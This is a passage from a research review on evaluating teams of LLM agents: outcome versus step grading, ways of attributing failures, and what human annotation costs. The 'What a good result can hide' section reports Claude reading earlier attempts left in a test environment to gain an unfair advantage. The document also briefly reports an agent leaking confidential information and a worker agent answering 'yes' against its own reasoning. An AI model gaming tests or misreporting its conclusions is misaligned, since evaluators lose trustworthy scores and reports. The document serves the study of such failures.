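The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to luck, but extra computing could still explain it. The single agent ran three times on each problem, and at least one run succeeded on 84 problems with Claude Fable 5 and on 72 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean can identify the successful attempt, so a user who ran the agent three times would get these scores. A single run by the team still did better with both models.

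Li, Shui and colleagues also compared token use. On problems that the single agent solved in only one or two of its three runs, the team used fewer tokens than the three runs combined. With Claude Fable 5, the median was 482,000 tokens for the team and 543,000 for the three runs. On problems where all three runs had failed, the team solved 9 of 16 with Claude Fable 5, using a median of 2 million tokens.

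The hard problems have no equal-budget comparison. No single-agent run solved them, so Li, Shui and colleagues conclude that repeated attempts don't help, but three failures are weak evidence for that. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a problem will fail three times in a row 73% of the time. With 11 attempts, it would succeed at least once 69% of the time. Two million tokens might be enough for about 11 attempts, judging by token use on the easier problems.

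Another experiment gives better evidence that coordination helped. The researchers built a version that split hard problems into parts and proved the parts in parallel, but had no coordinator to diagnose failures or change the overall plan. With Claude Fable 5, it solved 76 problems, compared with 77 for the single agent in the main test, so dividing the work was not enough on its own to improve the result.

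Even with Lean as the grader, the test problems needed checking. The team proved that six of the 100 FATE-X statements were false as written, so no agent could have proved them. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have counted these six as failures by the agents.

### What a good result can hide

An agent can reach a correct result by cheating. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of earlier attempts, which was still in the test environment. The score would look the same as one earned without cheating, and only someone who read the trace would notice.

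A team can also succeed while its agents ignore their roles, as the legal team from *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* did on science questions. So and colleagues measured how well each agent kept to its role with

R = S₁ × (1 − S₂)

Here S₁ is the similarity between the agent's instructions and its output, and S₂ is the average similarity between its output and the other agents' outputs. An agent scores well if it writes about what its role describes and doesn't repeat what the other agents write. Across six subjects, the correlation between R and accuracy ranged from −0.096 to 0.113, so the accuracy of the answers gave almost no indication of whether the agents had kept to their roles.

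The opposite also happened with a team designed for detective puzzles. On true-or-false general-knowledge questions, it kept 82% of its usual score for R but answered only 19.5% correctly. When So and colleagues had a model label 100 runs on unfamiliar subjects, 59.1% of the failures concerned the agents' roles or the flow of information between them.

R is a rough measure, however. An agent told to extract legal text will write about something other than legal text when it gets a physics question, which lowers S₁ even if the response is sensible. The fall to 22% on science questions may therefore overstate the breakdown. Roles do affect accuracy. Replacing a team's roles with ones designed for another subject lowered accuracy by an average of 13 percentage points, while replacing the connections between agents lowered it by only 1.2. The study covered two ways of designing teams automatically,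 and none of the agents used tools or searched the web.

A correct answer can also hide waste. In an early version of Anthropic's research system, one subagent investigated the 2021 car chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Other early versions started 50 subagents for simple queries. Recording total tokens and time along with the result lets an evaluator detect some of this waste without judging any steps, but the totals won't show which agents repeated each other's work.

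Agreement among the agents can also mislead a user who treats it as a sign of reliability. In another experiment in *PACE*, a debating team and a vote over independent answers were about equally accurate on exam questions. But the debaters all ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

Some harmful acts don't change the final state. In the dispute that Shekkizhar and colleagues describe, the vendor's agent revealed confidential information, but the settlement still passed every outcome check. A customer-service agent might also make a promise that company policy forbids, which wouldn't change the database. Outcome scores can also miss harm in failed runs, since a run that changes the wrong customer's booking may score zero, the same as one that does nothing.

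It is hard to tell from a wrong result where the failure occurred or how serious it was. Weinmeister points out that a small formatting bug at the end can hide an otherwise successful run. If the revenue team did everything else right but answered "65" instead of "$65 million", it could get the same grade as a team that never found either figure.

### The case for judging steps from the start

Weinmeister concludes from such examples that developers should evaluate the whole trajectory, including every tool call and change of state. An agent may reach the right answer despite a broken plan, and a developer who sees only the answer will leave the plan as it is, though it may fail on the next task. Because errors compound, long runs may also fail so often that the success rate alone gives the developer little guidance on what to improve.

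This is a strong reason to record every step from the start, since an evaluator can't inspect a step that nobody stored, but a weaker reason to grade every step. Early failures are often obvious from a few traces, and checkpoints can narrow down where the others occurred. Anthropic's developers read traces regularly, partly to find out whether a failure was the agent's mistake or the grader's.

Grading individual steps can also reward work that doesn't help solve the problem. On one FATE-X problem, the theorem-proving team based its work on a curve that turned out to be unsuitable. Its coordinator threw out 22 intermediate results, 19 of which the team had already proved, and the team finished the proof 1.4 hours after choosing a simpler curve. All 19 proofs were correct, so a grader that judged each step in isolation would have given them high marks. It might also have penalized the coordinator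 for discarding them.

The reply to Weinmeister is less convincing when a single step can do lasting damage. A developer whose agents can issue refunds or delete records shouldn't wait for the final result to learn that an agent refunded the wrong customer. But rules against particular actions are enough to catch such mistakes, without a reference path or a grade for every other step. The developer can apply these rules from the first run and still judge the rest of the work by its result.

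## Three ways to judge a step

A developer who decides to grade the revenue team's steps first has to decide what makes a step good. It might match a reference path that someone wrote in advance, make progress towards a subgoal such as finding company A's revenue, or simply not be the step that caused the run to fail. These standards often disagree:

| Step | Matches the reference path? | Makes progress? | Causes the failure? |
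|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher B reports $25 million before searcher A reports | No | Yes | No |
| Searcher A opens a page that lacks the figure, then tries another | No | No | No |
| Searcher A reports $30 million instead of $40 million | Yes, if only the order of actions counts | No | Perhaps |

The last answer is "perhaps" because the checker could still have caught the mistake.

### Matching a reference path

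The simplest check compares each step of a run with the step at the same position in one correct run, so it marks down a run if the searchers report in a different order. Ignoring the order would fix this, but the check would still penalize a team that finds the combined revenue in a single article and skips both searches.

The check can also pass a bad run. In the run that ends with $55 million, the same agents take the same kinds of action in the same order as in the reference, so the run scores 100% unless the evaluator also compares the figures.

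A reference path makes sense when the procedure itself is required, such as when a customer-service agent must confirm a caller's identity before changing an account. Even then, the requirement usually covers only the order of a few actions, and the rest of the run can vary.

*DynSTEER* replaces the single path with a graph of milestones, which are tool operations that a sound run should include. A language model writes about six plans for the task without seeing a reference solution or the final tests. Software then discards any plan that names a tool the agent doesn't have, puts steps in a circular order, or uses data that no earlier step produces. A milestone stays in the graph only if a majority of the remaining plans (at least four out of six) include it. A rule that one milestone must come before another needs the same majority.

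For the revenue question, the plans would probably differ on which company to look up first, so in the graph both look-ups would come before the addition, in either order. A run gets credit for a milestone only after it has reached the ones before it, so a team can't get credit for adding two figures it hasn't found.

The majority rule reduces the penalty for unusual routes but doesn't remove it. If four plans look up the companies separately and two search for an article with the total, both look-ups become milestones, and a team that finds the article will miss them. The graphs also differ somewhat from those that experts drew for ToolSandbox, a test of tool-using assistants. The graphs included 81.9% of the experts' tool operations, but only 75.3% of the dangerous operations the experts had listed.

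### Progress towards a subgoal

Milestones also help measure progress. A single action is often too small to judge. For example, opening a page that lacks the figure is a normal part of searching. *DynSTEER* therefore scores a whole stage at a time. A stage ends when the agent reaches a milestone and begins at the last earlier milestone that every route must pass through, so it includes any work on parallel branches. The scores cover up to seven qualities, including progress, safety, efficiency and recovery from errors.

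An evaluator can use these scores to stop a run early. *DynSTEER* stops a run if the agent attempts a dangerous action, if a stage scores very badly, or if the agent takes 16 actions in a row without reaching a new milestone. On recorded runs by four models working as single agents, these rules would have saved 17.74% of the steps on ToolSandbox and 8.40% on 39 coding tasks. But stopping a run early turns a success into a failure if the run would have recovered.

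Scoring by stages also spread the four models further apart than scoring whole runs did. On ToolSandbox, the standard deviation of their average scores rose from 2.24 to 3.45 points. This is weak evidence that stage scores are more accurate, since a consistent scoring error could have the same effect. On the coding tasks, the two methods ranked only four of the six pairs of models in the same order.

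A missed milestone, like a missed checkpoint, is only a clue to what went wrong. An agent can also make progress towards a subgoal that turns out to be useless, as with the theorem-proving team's 19 correct but discarded proofs.

### Two definitions of the decisive step

To find out why a run failed, researchers look for its decisive step. In Zhang and colleagues' definition, Z(τ) is 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. An evaluator takes a mistake at step t and imagines replacing it with a correct action. The earlier steps stay as they were, and the later ones change as needed to be correct. If τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the altered run, the mistake is decisive when

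Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

so that correcting it turns a failure into a success. Several mistakes may meet this condition, and the decisive step is the earliest of them:

t* = min {t : the mistake at step t is decisive}

The responsible agent is the one that acted at that step, φ(t*).

Chen and colleagues instead look for the point of no return:

t* = min {t : every feasible continuation after step t fails}

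They also take the agents' roles into account. If a later agent's job is to catch a mistake, the run is recoverable until that agent misses it. In their example, one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to notice it two steps later, so the decisive step is the verifier's.

Suppose searcher A reports $30 million, everyone else has the right information, and the checker approves the figures. Correcting step 2 gives $65 million. Correcting step 4 also works, because the checker rejects the figure and searcher A looks again. Both mistakes are decisive by Zhang and colleagues' definition, so the earlier one counts, and searcher A is responsible. By Chen and colleagues' definition, the run was still recoverable after step 2 because the checker had yet to review the figures, so the decisive step is step 4 and the checker is responsible.

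Now suppose that searcher B also errs and reports $20 million instead of $25 million. The checker approves both figures and the orchestrator answers $50 million. Correcting only searcher A's figure gives $60 million, and correcting only searcher B's gives $55 million, so neither correction rescues the run by itself. The verdict depends on what happens to the later steps:

- If the later mistakes are corrected too, as Zhang and colleagues specify, correcting step 2 leads to $65 million, and step 2 is decisive.
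- If searcher B and the checker repeat their mistakes, neither searcher's step is decisive. Correcting the checker's approval could still save the run, but only if both searchers then find the right figures.
- If the same agents run again from step 2, as in *ReCast*'s version of the definition, the result depends on whether searcher B happens to err again.

Chen and colleagues' definition still gives step 4, because a good checker would have caught both errors.

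If an evaluator corrects the first mistake in a run and every later one, no mistakes are left, so the run should succeed. Taken literally, Zhang and colleagues' definition therefore always picks out the first mistake, even if another agent noticed and repaired it before the run failed for a different reason. They can't have intended this, since they say that some mistakes don't lead to failure.

The annotators who labelled Who&When, a collection of failed runs, didn't apply the formula literally. Their instructions were to choose the agent that had made the most serious mistake, then one of that agent's steps, with some subjectivity allowed. The labels are therefore expert judgements about severity as well as timing, and nobody tested them by replaying the runs.

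Chen and colleagues' formula also has a problem. Language models are unpredictable, so the orchestrator might look up company A's revenue itself even after the checker's approval. Applied strictly, the formula would not treat failure as inevitable until the orchestrator answered at step 5. Their rule about roles avoids this problem by counting only recoveries that some agent was supposed to make. The rule works well for a team with a designated checker but is harder to apply to a team of equals, where anyone might have noticed the mistake.

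The choice of definition matters more for a team than for a single agent. If one agent found the wrong figure and then approved it in its own review, the step at fault would depend on the definition, but the agent would be the same. In the revenue team the agent differs too, so a developer using Zhang and colleagues' definition would start by repairing the searcher, and one using Chen and colleagues' would start with the checker. Both repairs could be useful, because a better searcher makes fewer mistakes and a better checker also catches those made by searcher B.

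### Replaying the run

An evaluator can test a suspected cause by replaying the run. The software restores everything to its state just before the step, substitutes a different action, and lets the same agents continue to the end. The evaluator then grades the new result.

One replay is not enough, because the agents might have succeeded on a second attempt without any correction. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with this by adding a placebo, which is a replay that keeps the agent's original action. They define the effect of a replacement, which they call causal repair, as

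causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

and estimate each rate from five replays. Suppose that only searcher A errs, that the checker catches such an error half the time, and that a rejected figure always gets fixed. With enough replays, the results would be:

| Action replaced | Success with replacement | Success with original action | Causal repair |
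|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2: searcher A reports $40 million | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| Step 4: checker rejects the figure | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

Step 4 scores higher even though the error began at step 2. The placebo for step 2 succeeds half the time because the run was still recoverable then, and step 4 is decisive by Chen and colleagues' criterion for the same reason. Canale and Soulis note that an effective place to intervene need not be the earliest cause.

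Testing every step of a 20-step run with ten replays per step takes 200 replays for one failure. Most of these replays start partway through the run, so they contain about 2,100 steps in total, the same number as in 105 complete runs. Adding a placebo at every step doubles this. Chen and colleagues' collection has 220 failed runs, and if each had 20 steps, testing them all would take 44,000 replays, not counting placebos.

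Even ten replays give only a rough estimate. If five of the ten succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 24% to 76%. Someone also has to supply a correct action for each step the evaluator wants to test.

Evaluators can save money by testing fewer steps. Canale and Soulis ask a model to examine the failed run and propose one replacement action, which takes ten replays including the placebo. Chen and colleagues test at most three suspected steps and watch only the three steps after each correction. They don't finish the runs because many failures come from design flaws that may make the system fail again after the correction, and because random differences accumulate as a replay continues. Their shorter test can show that a correction improved the agents' immediate behaviour, but not that it would have saved the run.

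Replay also requires an environment that the evaluator can restore. Canale and Soulis built a simulated online shop whose software returns the same result for the same request. Before they change anything, they check that the replay reproduces every recorded observation exactly. The revenue team reads live web pages, which may have changed since the original run. Its two searchers also work at the same time, so restoring the moment before step 2 means restoring searcher B halfway through its search.

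Canale and Soulis kept only failures that were likely to recur. A single agent had to fail a task in at least two of three attempts, including the original one, and it could succeed in at most 20% of placebo replays. This left 62 failures, on which placebo replays succeeded 3.5% of the time on average. The restriction makes the effect of a correction easier to see, but it excludes the occasional failures that make an agent unreliable. For five of the 62, none of the 13 models they tested found a single action that helped. Those failures may have needed more than one correction, or the models may have missed one that would have worked.

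### Redrawing a step instead of correcting it

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need anyone to write a correct action. The software uses the same model to regenerate the action at one step, continues the run from there, and measures how often the result is still bad.

Redrawing one step also redraws all the later ones. The orchestrator's assignment at step 1 was fine, but redrawing it gives searcher A a second chance to find the right figure. Many of the new runs will succeed, so step 1 will look responsible for the failure. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which redrawing still makes a statistically clear difference, and calls it the point of commitment.

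If the checker sometimes catches errors like searcher A's, the point of commitment in the revenue run is step 4. If it never does, rerunning step 4 changes nothing, and the point of commitment moves back to step 2. Shah's rule gives the latest step that could have saved the run, whereas Zhang and colleagues' rule gives the earliest. Shah's rule can also miss a mistake that an agent makes consistently. If searcher A always misreads the company's accounts, rerunning its step won't help, and no step will appear to matter. To detect such a mistake, the evaluator has to force a different action, which Shah's software also allows.

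When several steps fail together, Shah divides the blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a result among the people who produced it. Suppose that, in the run where both searchers err and the checker approves, each agent would get its step right if it tried again. The calculation starts with all three steps right and restores the original mistakes one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. In each order, the blame goes to the step whose mistake turns the run into a failure. That step is the checker's in four orders and each searcher's in one, so the checker gets two-thirds of the blame and each searcher gets one-sixth. In the run where only searcher A errs, searcher A and the checker get half each.

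This avoids choosing between the earliest and the latest step, but it takes a lot of computation. A 20-step run has more than a million possible combinations of original and redrawn steps, so Shah estimates the shares from a random sample. In a small artificial example, where the result was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong, the method gave those steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step almost nothing. The test supports the arithmetic, but its steps were far simpler than the actions of real agents.

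### Failures with no point of no return

Many failed runs never reach a point of no return before they end. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) looked for such a point in 596 failures by a single agent, using the small model Llama-3.1-8B. The agent handled simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop, and success depended on the final state of a database.

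One test stopped each recorded run after every step and applied the actions from a correct solution. If those actions could still produce the right database, the run was recoverable at that point. A run had a verifiable decisive step if it became unrecoverable at some point. One replay from each point is enough because the test replays database operations without calling the language model again.

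Only 66 of the 596 failures, or 11.1%, had such a step. Most of the others were omissions, in which the agent stopped too soon without doing anything irreversible. In one similar run by a larger model, the agent looked up a customer's details and then transferred the customer to a human without changing the reservation. By convention, Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gives up as the decisive step, which is usually at or near the end of the run.

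Most of the runs in that 89% had no action that made success impossible, but their failures could still have had a cause. If the agent had changed the reservation instead of transferring the customer, the run might have succeeded, so the transfer could be decisive by Zhang and colleagues' definition. The revenue run also had no action that made success impossible, because anyone could still look up the right figure after receiving a wrong one in a message.

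The share also depends heavily on the task and the agent. It was 36.4% for the airline and 2.3% for the shop. In smaller sets of airline failures, it ranged from 35.3% with Llama-3.1-8B to zero with Mistral-24B. It was 87.4% of 199 failures by an agent using GPT-4.1 on telephone-support tasks from another test.

Even the definition of "recoverable" can change the result. Naagarajan and Streif took 198 failed runs by a coding agent, applied the reference fix after each step, and ran the tests again. In 7.6% of the runs, the repaired program eventually could no longer pass the tests. When they instead counted a run as unrecoverable once the fix could no longer be inserted into the agent's altered code, the figure was 52.4%. They did not study teams this way, and in a team another agent may be able to continue a task after one gives up.

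### Naming several steps

Some researchers no longer look for a single decisive step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several reasonable explanations because people can have different ideas of what the agents should have done. Its answer is a set of steps, each with a reason:

F(τ) = {(t₁, r₁), (t₂, r₂), …}

For the run with one wrong figure, the set might include step 2, because searcher A read the wrong year, and step 4, because the checker approved a figure without looking at its source. Someone who thinks the orchestrator should have asked for the source could add step 1.

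*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) organises the answer by agent. It lists each faulty agent's faulty steps and kinds of failure, so the entry for the checker would contain step 4 and a label such as "incorrect verification". This is useful when one agent errs repeatedly or several agents err in different ways. However, the paper's test of how well its model finds the original fault still uses one responsible agent and one step per run.

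Evidence suggests that failed runs often contain several errors. Naagarajan and Streif report that TRAIL, a collection of 143 agent traces in which people marked the errors, has more than one error in 81.1% of its traces and about four per trace on average. A single label can also mislead a reader about the other steps, since *ReCast* points out that unlabeled steps may contain errors too.

A longer list isn't always more helpful, since a developer still has to decide what to repair first. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) still look for one decisive step, but they first trace how the errors spread. A language model starts where the failure becomes visible, such as the wrong answer at step 5, and works backwards through the steps that supplied information to that point. It then works forwards and marks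 where each error first appears, where it changes, and where an agent passes it on or corrects it.

In the revenue run, the $30 million figure first appears at step 2, the checker approves it at step 4, and the orchestrator includes it in the $55 million total at step 5. The orchestrator added correctly, so its answer is only a symptom of the earlier error. Searcher B's report is not on this path because searcher B never used searcher A's figure. But Jiang and colleagues' model connects each step to the next one in the log, so it would link the two searchers even though they worked independently.

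Liao and colleagues look separately for loops, in which agents keep pursuing the same goal without getting closer to it. The plan-and-revise team was in a loop when it repeatedly rejected a correct answer until time ran out. No single rejection made failure inevitable, so their method looks for the step that started the loop or first kept it going.

The method selects at most four suspected steps in total from the errors and loops. A model then judges whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. This takes much less computation than replay, but the verdict is a prediction that nobody tests by rerunning the agents.

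The method also needs a rule for judging the checker. An agent that only passes on another agent's error doesn't normally count as the cause, unless it adds a new error or makes an important decision about how the run continues. The checker's approval passed on searcher A's figure, but it was also an important decision, since it allowed the orchestrator to use that figure.

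## What it costs people to annotate every step

A definition of the decisive step is useful only if someone can apply it to real runs. Researchers have mostly relied on human annotators for this, and several have recorded how long the annotation took.

Suppose an annotator receives the trace of the revenue run that ended in $55 million instead of $65 million. The annotator reads the orchestrator's assignments to check that they specified the right year, then follows searcher A's reasoning across its searches and opens the pages it visited. If one of those pages gives $40 million, searcher A overlooked or misread it. If none does, searcher A may have searched badly, or the company may not have published the figure.

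To judge the checker, the annotator has to find out whether it saw those pages too. Annotating a single agent's run takes much of the same work, but the annotator has only one history to follow. Finally, the annotator has to decide which mistake mattered most, since several agents erred in many of the failed runs that Zhang and colleagues studied.

### Half an hour per failure

Zhang and colleagues had three experts label the 184 failures in Who&When, which come from 127 teams of agents. The experts divided the failures equally. For each one, they named the responsible agent and the decisive step, explained the mistake, and recorded whether they were certain. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed. Finally, each expert checked another's labels.

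The three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the work, a total of 84.3 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were still uncertain about 15% to 30% of their initial labels.

The average would have been higher if more of the runs had long logs. Software generated 126 of the 127 teams, each for a single task, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 failures come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team whose logs run to as many as 130 steps. Zhang and colleagues tested Magentic-One on only 30 tasks from GAIA, the set of research questions, because the team's long logs were so hard to annotate.

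*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) reports a time that looks similar at first. Most of its 148 traces come from a team of agents that answers GAIA questions, and the rest come from a single coding agent. Four annotators with software debugging experience looked for every error, not just the decisive one. They found 841 errors and recorded the type, evidence and severity of each. According to the paper's ethics statement, each trace took 30 to 40 minutes and annotators were paid $12.66 per trace, or $19 to $25 an hour.

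According to an appendix, the 30 to 40 minutes cover only the first pass. Machine-learning researchers then verified the labels in four rounds, which brought the total to about 110 minutes for a GAIA trace and 120 for a coding trace. That implies about 20 minutes per round. The Who&When experts also checked agents' claims against outside web pages. Nobody did that here, and Deshpande and colleagues note that it would take longer.

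The first-pass times also allow a rough comparison between a team and a single agent. Deshpande and colleagues divide a trace into spans, which are logged units of work such as a call to a model or a tool. The team's traces averaged about 8 spans and took 30 minutes to annotate, while the coding agent's averaged about 33 and took 40 minutes. That is about 3.6 minutes per span for the team and 1.2 for the coding agent. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since answering research questions and repairing software produce very different traces.

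### How far annotators agree

Annotating every step takes time, and a label is of little use if another expert would have chosen a different one. TRAIL describes its agreement as high because reviewers of 63 traces changed only 5.3% of the spans from GAIA and 5.6% of those from coding tasks. But most spans contain no error, so there was often nothing to change. At the dataset's usual error rates, about 360 of the 1,141 reviewed spans would contain errors. The reviewers changed 62 spans, about a sixth of that number.

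Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, later found inconsistencies in TRAIL's labels. In one trace, the agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with invalid settings. In two steps the annotators marked the error on the tool's span, and in the next two they marked it on the span of the model that wrote the call. TRAIL's error types also overlap. When one model answered from memory instead of using its search agent, the annotators recorded both "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance". In other cases, an annotator's explanation contradicted the text of the span. Madvil and colleagues, who work for the evaluation company Deepchecks, give examples but don't measure how common these problems are.

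A better test is to have people label the same runs independently and then correct their agreement for chance. Cohen's kappa does this for two annotators:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Suppose they name the same agent in 80% of failures and would do so by chance in 30%. Kappa is then 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71.

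Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if they haven't all labelled every run. Like kappa, it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

Chen and colleagues had three annotators label the 220 failures in their collection, TraceElephant, in three rounds much like those for Who&When. Before any discussion, alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the decisive step. Raw agreement probably differed more, because alpha corrects for chance and annotators are much more likely to choose the same agent by chance than the same step. If chance agreement was 30% for agents and 4% for steps, the annotators named the same agent about 80% of the time and the same step about 65%. They had the full inputs and outputs of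 every step, so missing information can't explain much of the disagreement.

The experts then discussed their labels until they all agreed. That gives each run a single answer, but it doesn't show that another group of experts would have reached the same one.

Agreement on the step was somewhat higher in *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents. For a failed run, the annotator starts with the failing test, finds the step that produced the error, and traces back through the decisions that led to it until the earlier steps contain no error. Two people independently labelled a random 15% of the runs, and their kappa for the first harmful decision was 0.73.

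The higher figure doesn't show that working backwards is the more reliable method, because the conditions were favourable. The annotators had written the paper themselves, and they had a reference solution and access to the environment. They also had a failing test as a definite place to start, which a wrong answer to a research question may not provide.

### Four questions about every step

In Who&When, the annotators read the whole run but label only one step. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators labelled every step in runs by single agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Each of the 305 tasks has a list of subgoals, such as creating a spreadsheet and then adding a chart to it. For each step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress towards it, and whether the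 step completed it.

The annotation produced 67,264 labels and took more than 5,000 person-hours. An annotator spent between 5 and 20 hours on each task. Including the reviewers' time, the average was at least 16 hours per task, for runs of about 55 steps. That is roughly 36 times as long as the Who&When experts spent on each failure.

Quality control adds to the work of annotating every step. Wang and colleagues first had reviewers comment on an annotator's finished labels, but the reviewers found it hard to give thorough feedback on such long runs. The team then had each reviewer label the run independently before seeing the annotator's work. If the two disagreed on more than 5% of the steps, the run went back for correction.

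The annotators' initial agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.987 for the subgoal, 0.847 for feasibility, 0.869 for progress and 0.940 for completion. These questions are narrower than asking which mistake caused a failure, and the annotator can often see the answer on the screen. Wang and colleagues also removed tasks whose goals were unclear or whose subgoals didn't depend on one another in sequence. They would have removed the revenue task, because its two searches are independent. Annotators might agree less about a team that works on several subgoals at once.

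Wang and colleagues used the labels to test model judges. The table compares the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort, with a second person. The scores are macro-F1 out of 100, which weights each possible answer equally, so a judge can't score well by always giving the most common one.

| Question about each step | Second person | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
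| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

By the end of a run, the judge was right about whether a subgoal was complete in 94.1% of cases, almost as often as the second person (95.6%). Judging all 305 runs cost about $250.

The model was much worse at judging whether a step had helped, which matters most to an evaluator who grades steps. It also overestimated feasibility. People judged the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while the model did so in only 5.1%. An evaluator could reasonably use this judge to count completed subgoals, but not to decide which steps were wasted.

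### A budget for one version

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks and runs a team of agents five times on each because the results vary. If an annotator needs 30 minutes per run, a first pass through the 500 runs would take 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. It would cost $6,330 at the rate Deshpande and colleagues paid.

The total depends heavily on what the annotators have to do:

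| Work on each run | Time per run | Time for 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Find the decisive mistake | 30 minutes | 250 hours |
| Mark every error and verify the labels, as in TRAIL | 110 minutes | about 920 hours |
| Answer four questions about each step, as in OSWorld-Pro | 16.4 hours | 8,200 hours |

The last figure is about four years of full-time work for one person. It assumes runs as long as those in OSWorld-Pro, so shorter runs would take less time to annotate.

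Five runs per task may also be too few to compare two versions. At the typical noise level Bjarnason and colleagues measured in coding agents, detecting a two-point improvement took nine runs of each of 500 tasks. Annotating those 4,500 runs at 30 minutes each would take 2,250 hours per version, while automated tests can grade their outcomes with almost no human time.

### Why labels expire

The 250 hours of annotation cover only one version of the team, because each label applies to the trajectory that the annotator read. Suppose an annotator marks step 2 as an error because searcher A reported the wrong year, and the developer then rewrites searcher A's instructions. In the next run, step 2 might be a correct report from searcher A or a report from searcher B, so the developer can't use the old label to judge it.

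Annotators can't even reuse the labels for another run of the same version. Bjarnason and colleagues' coding runs diverged almost at once, so a mistake in one run may not occur in another, or may occur at a different step.

A change in the logging software can also make step numbers useless. Chen and colleagues point out that the Who&When logs record some of Magentic-One's decisions about which agent acts next as several steps. Their own collection counts steps differently, so the same behaviour by the same agents would have different step numbers in the two collections.

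An answer key stays valid when the developer changes the team of agents, so the developer has to write it only once. If writing and checking the right answer takes half an hour for each of 100 tasks, the key takes 50 hours, even if the developer uses it to test ten versions of the team. Annotating five runs per task for all ten versions would take 2,500 hours, at half an hour per run.

Old labels are still useful. A developer can use them to test a model judge, which is the main purpose of Who&When, TRAIL and TraceElephant. They can also turn a labelled failure into a repeatable test, for example by giving each new version of the checker the wrong $30 million figure to see whether it catches the error. But old failures may be a poor guide to what a new team gets wrong. The agents in Who&When's generated teams all used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

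### Labelling only the failures

The simplest way to reduce the work is to grade the outcomes first and annotate only the failed runs. If the team succeeds in 60% of its 500 runs, this leaves 200 failures and cuts the work from 250 hours to 100. Chen and colleagues did this when they labelled 220 failures out of 380 runs. This saves less time when the team is unreliable, which is also when the developer most needs to know what is going wrong.

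Successful runs can contain errors too, and a developer who reads only failed runs would miss them. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that correctly named an actor after eight wasted search cycles. When the coordinator asked a worker to confirm that the man was an actor, the worker reasoned that he was a software engineer but answered yes.

Without successful runs for comparison, it is also hard to tell which errors cause failure. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied teams whose agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The researchers had a model label 500 successful runs without telling it that the runs had succeeded, and it found at least one error in 91.2% of them.

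| Type of error | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |

Faulty reasoning was as common in the successes as in the failures, where it appeared in a third of runs. Someone who read only the failures might try to fix it first. The runs more likely failed because the team didn't correct its mistakes, though an agent may also fail to correct itself because the question is hard. A developer could learn much of this by annotating a few successful runs along with the failures.

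### Reading a sample

Pitre and colleagues had 3,211 failed runs, far too many for people to read. They used models to build a list of failure types and label the runs, then had three annotators check each run in a random sample of 200. The annotators first described what had gone wrong in their own words, without seeing the list, and 93.4% of the errors they described matched one of its detailed categories. This was a better test than asking them to approve the list, because they could find something the models had missed.

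The annotators then applied the list themselves. The average overlap (Jaccard similarity) between their sets of labels was 0.82 for the broad categories and 0.73 for the detailed ones. This measure isn't corrected for chance, so these figures can't be compared directly with a kappa or an alpha.

Samples are more reliable for common kinds of failure than for rare ones. If a kind of failure occurs in a share f of the failed runs, the chance that it appears at least once in a random sample of n is

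1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A sample of 50 runs is almost certain to include a failure that occurs in 10% of runs. The chance is 92% for a failure that occurs in 5% of runs and only 39% for one that occurs in 1%. Pitre and colleagues report that their broad categories stabilised relatively quickly. This is expected, since the two most common categories, failure to recover from mistakes and faulty group decisions, occurred in 94.9% and 83.4% of the failed runs. Nearly 30% of all their categories each occurred in fewer than 5% of the failed runs.

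Fifty failures would take about 25 hours to annotate at 30 minutes each, which is manageable for many developers. They could use the sample to find the team's main weaknesses, but not to measure small improvements reliably. If the checker is at fault in 30% of the sampled failures, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 17% to 43%. Rare failures that do serious damage need a separate search, such as an automatic check for forbidden actions in every run.

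### Making each label cheaper

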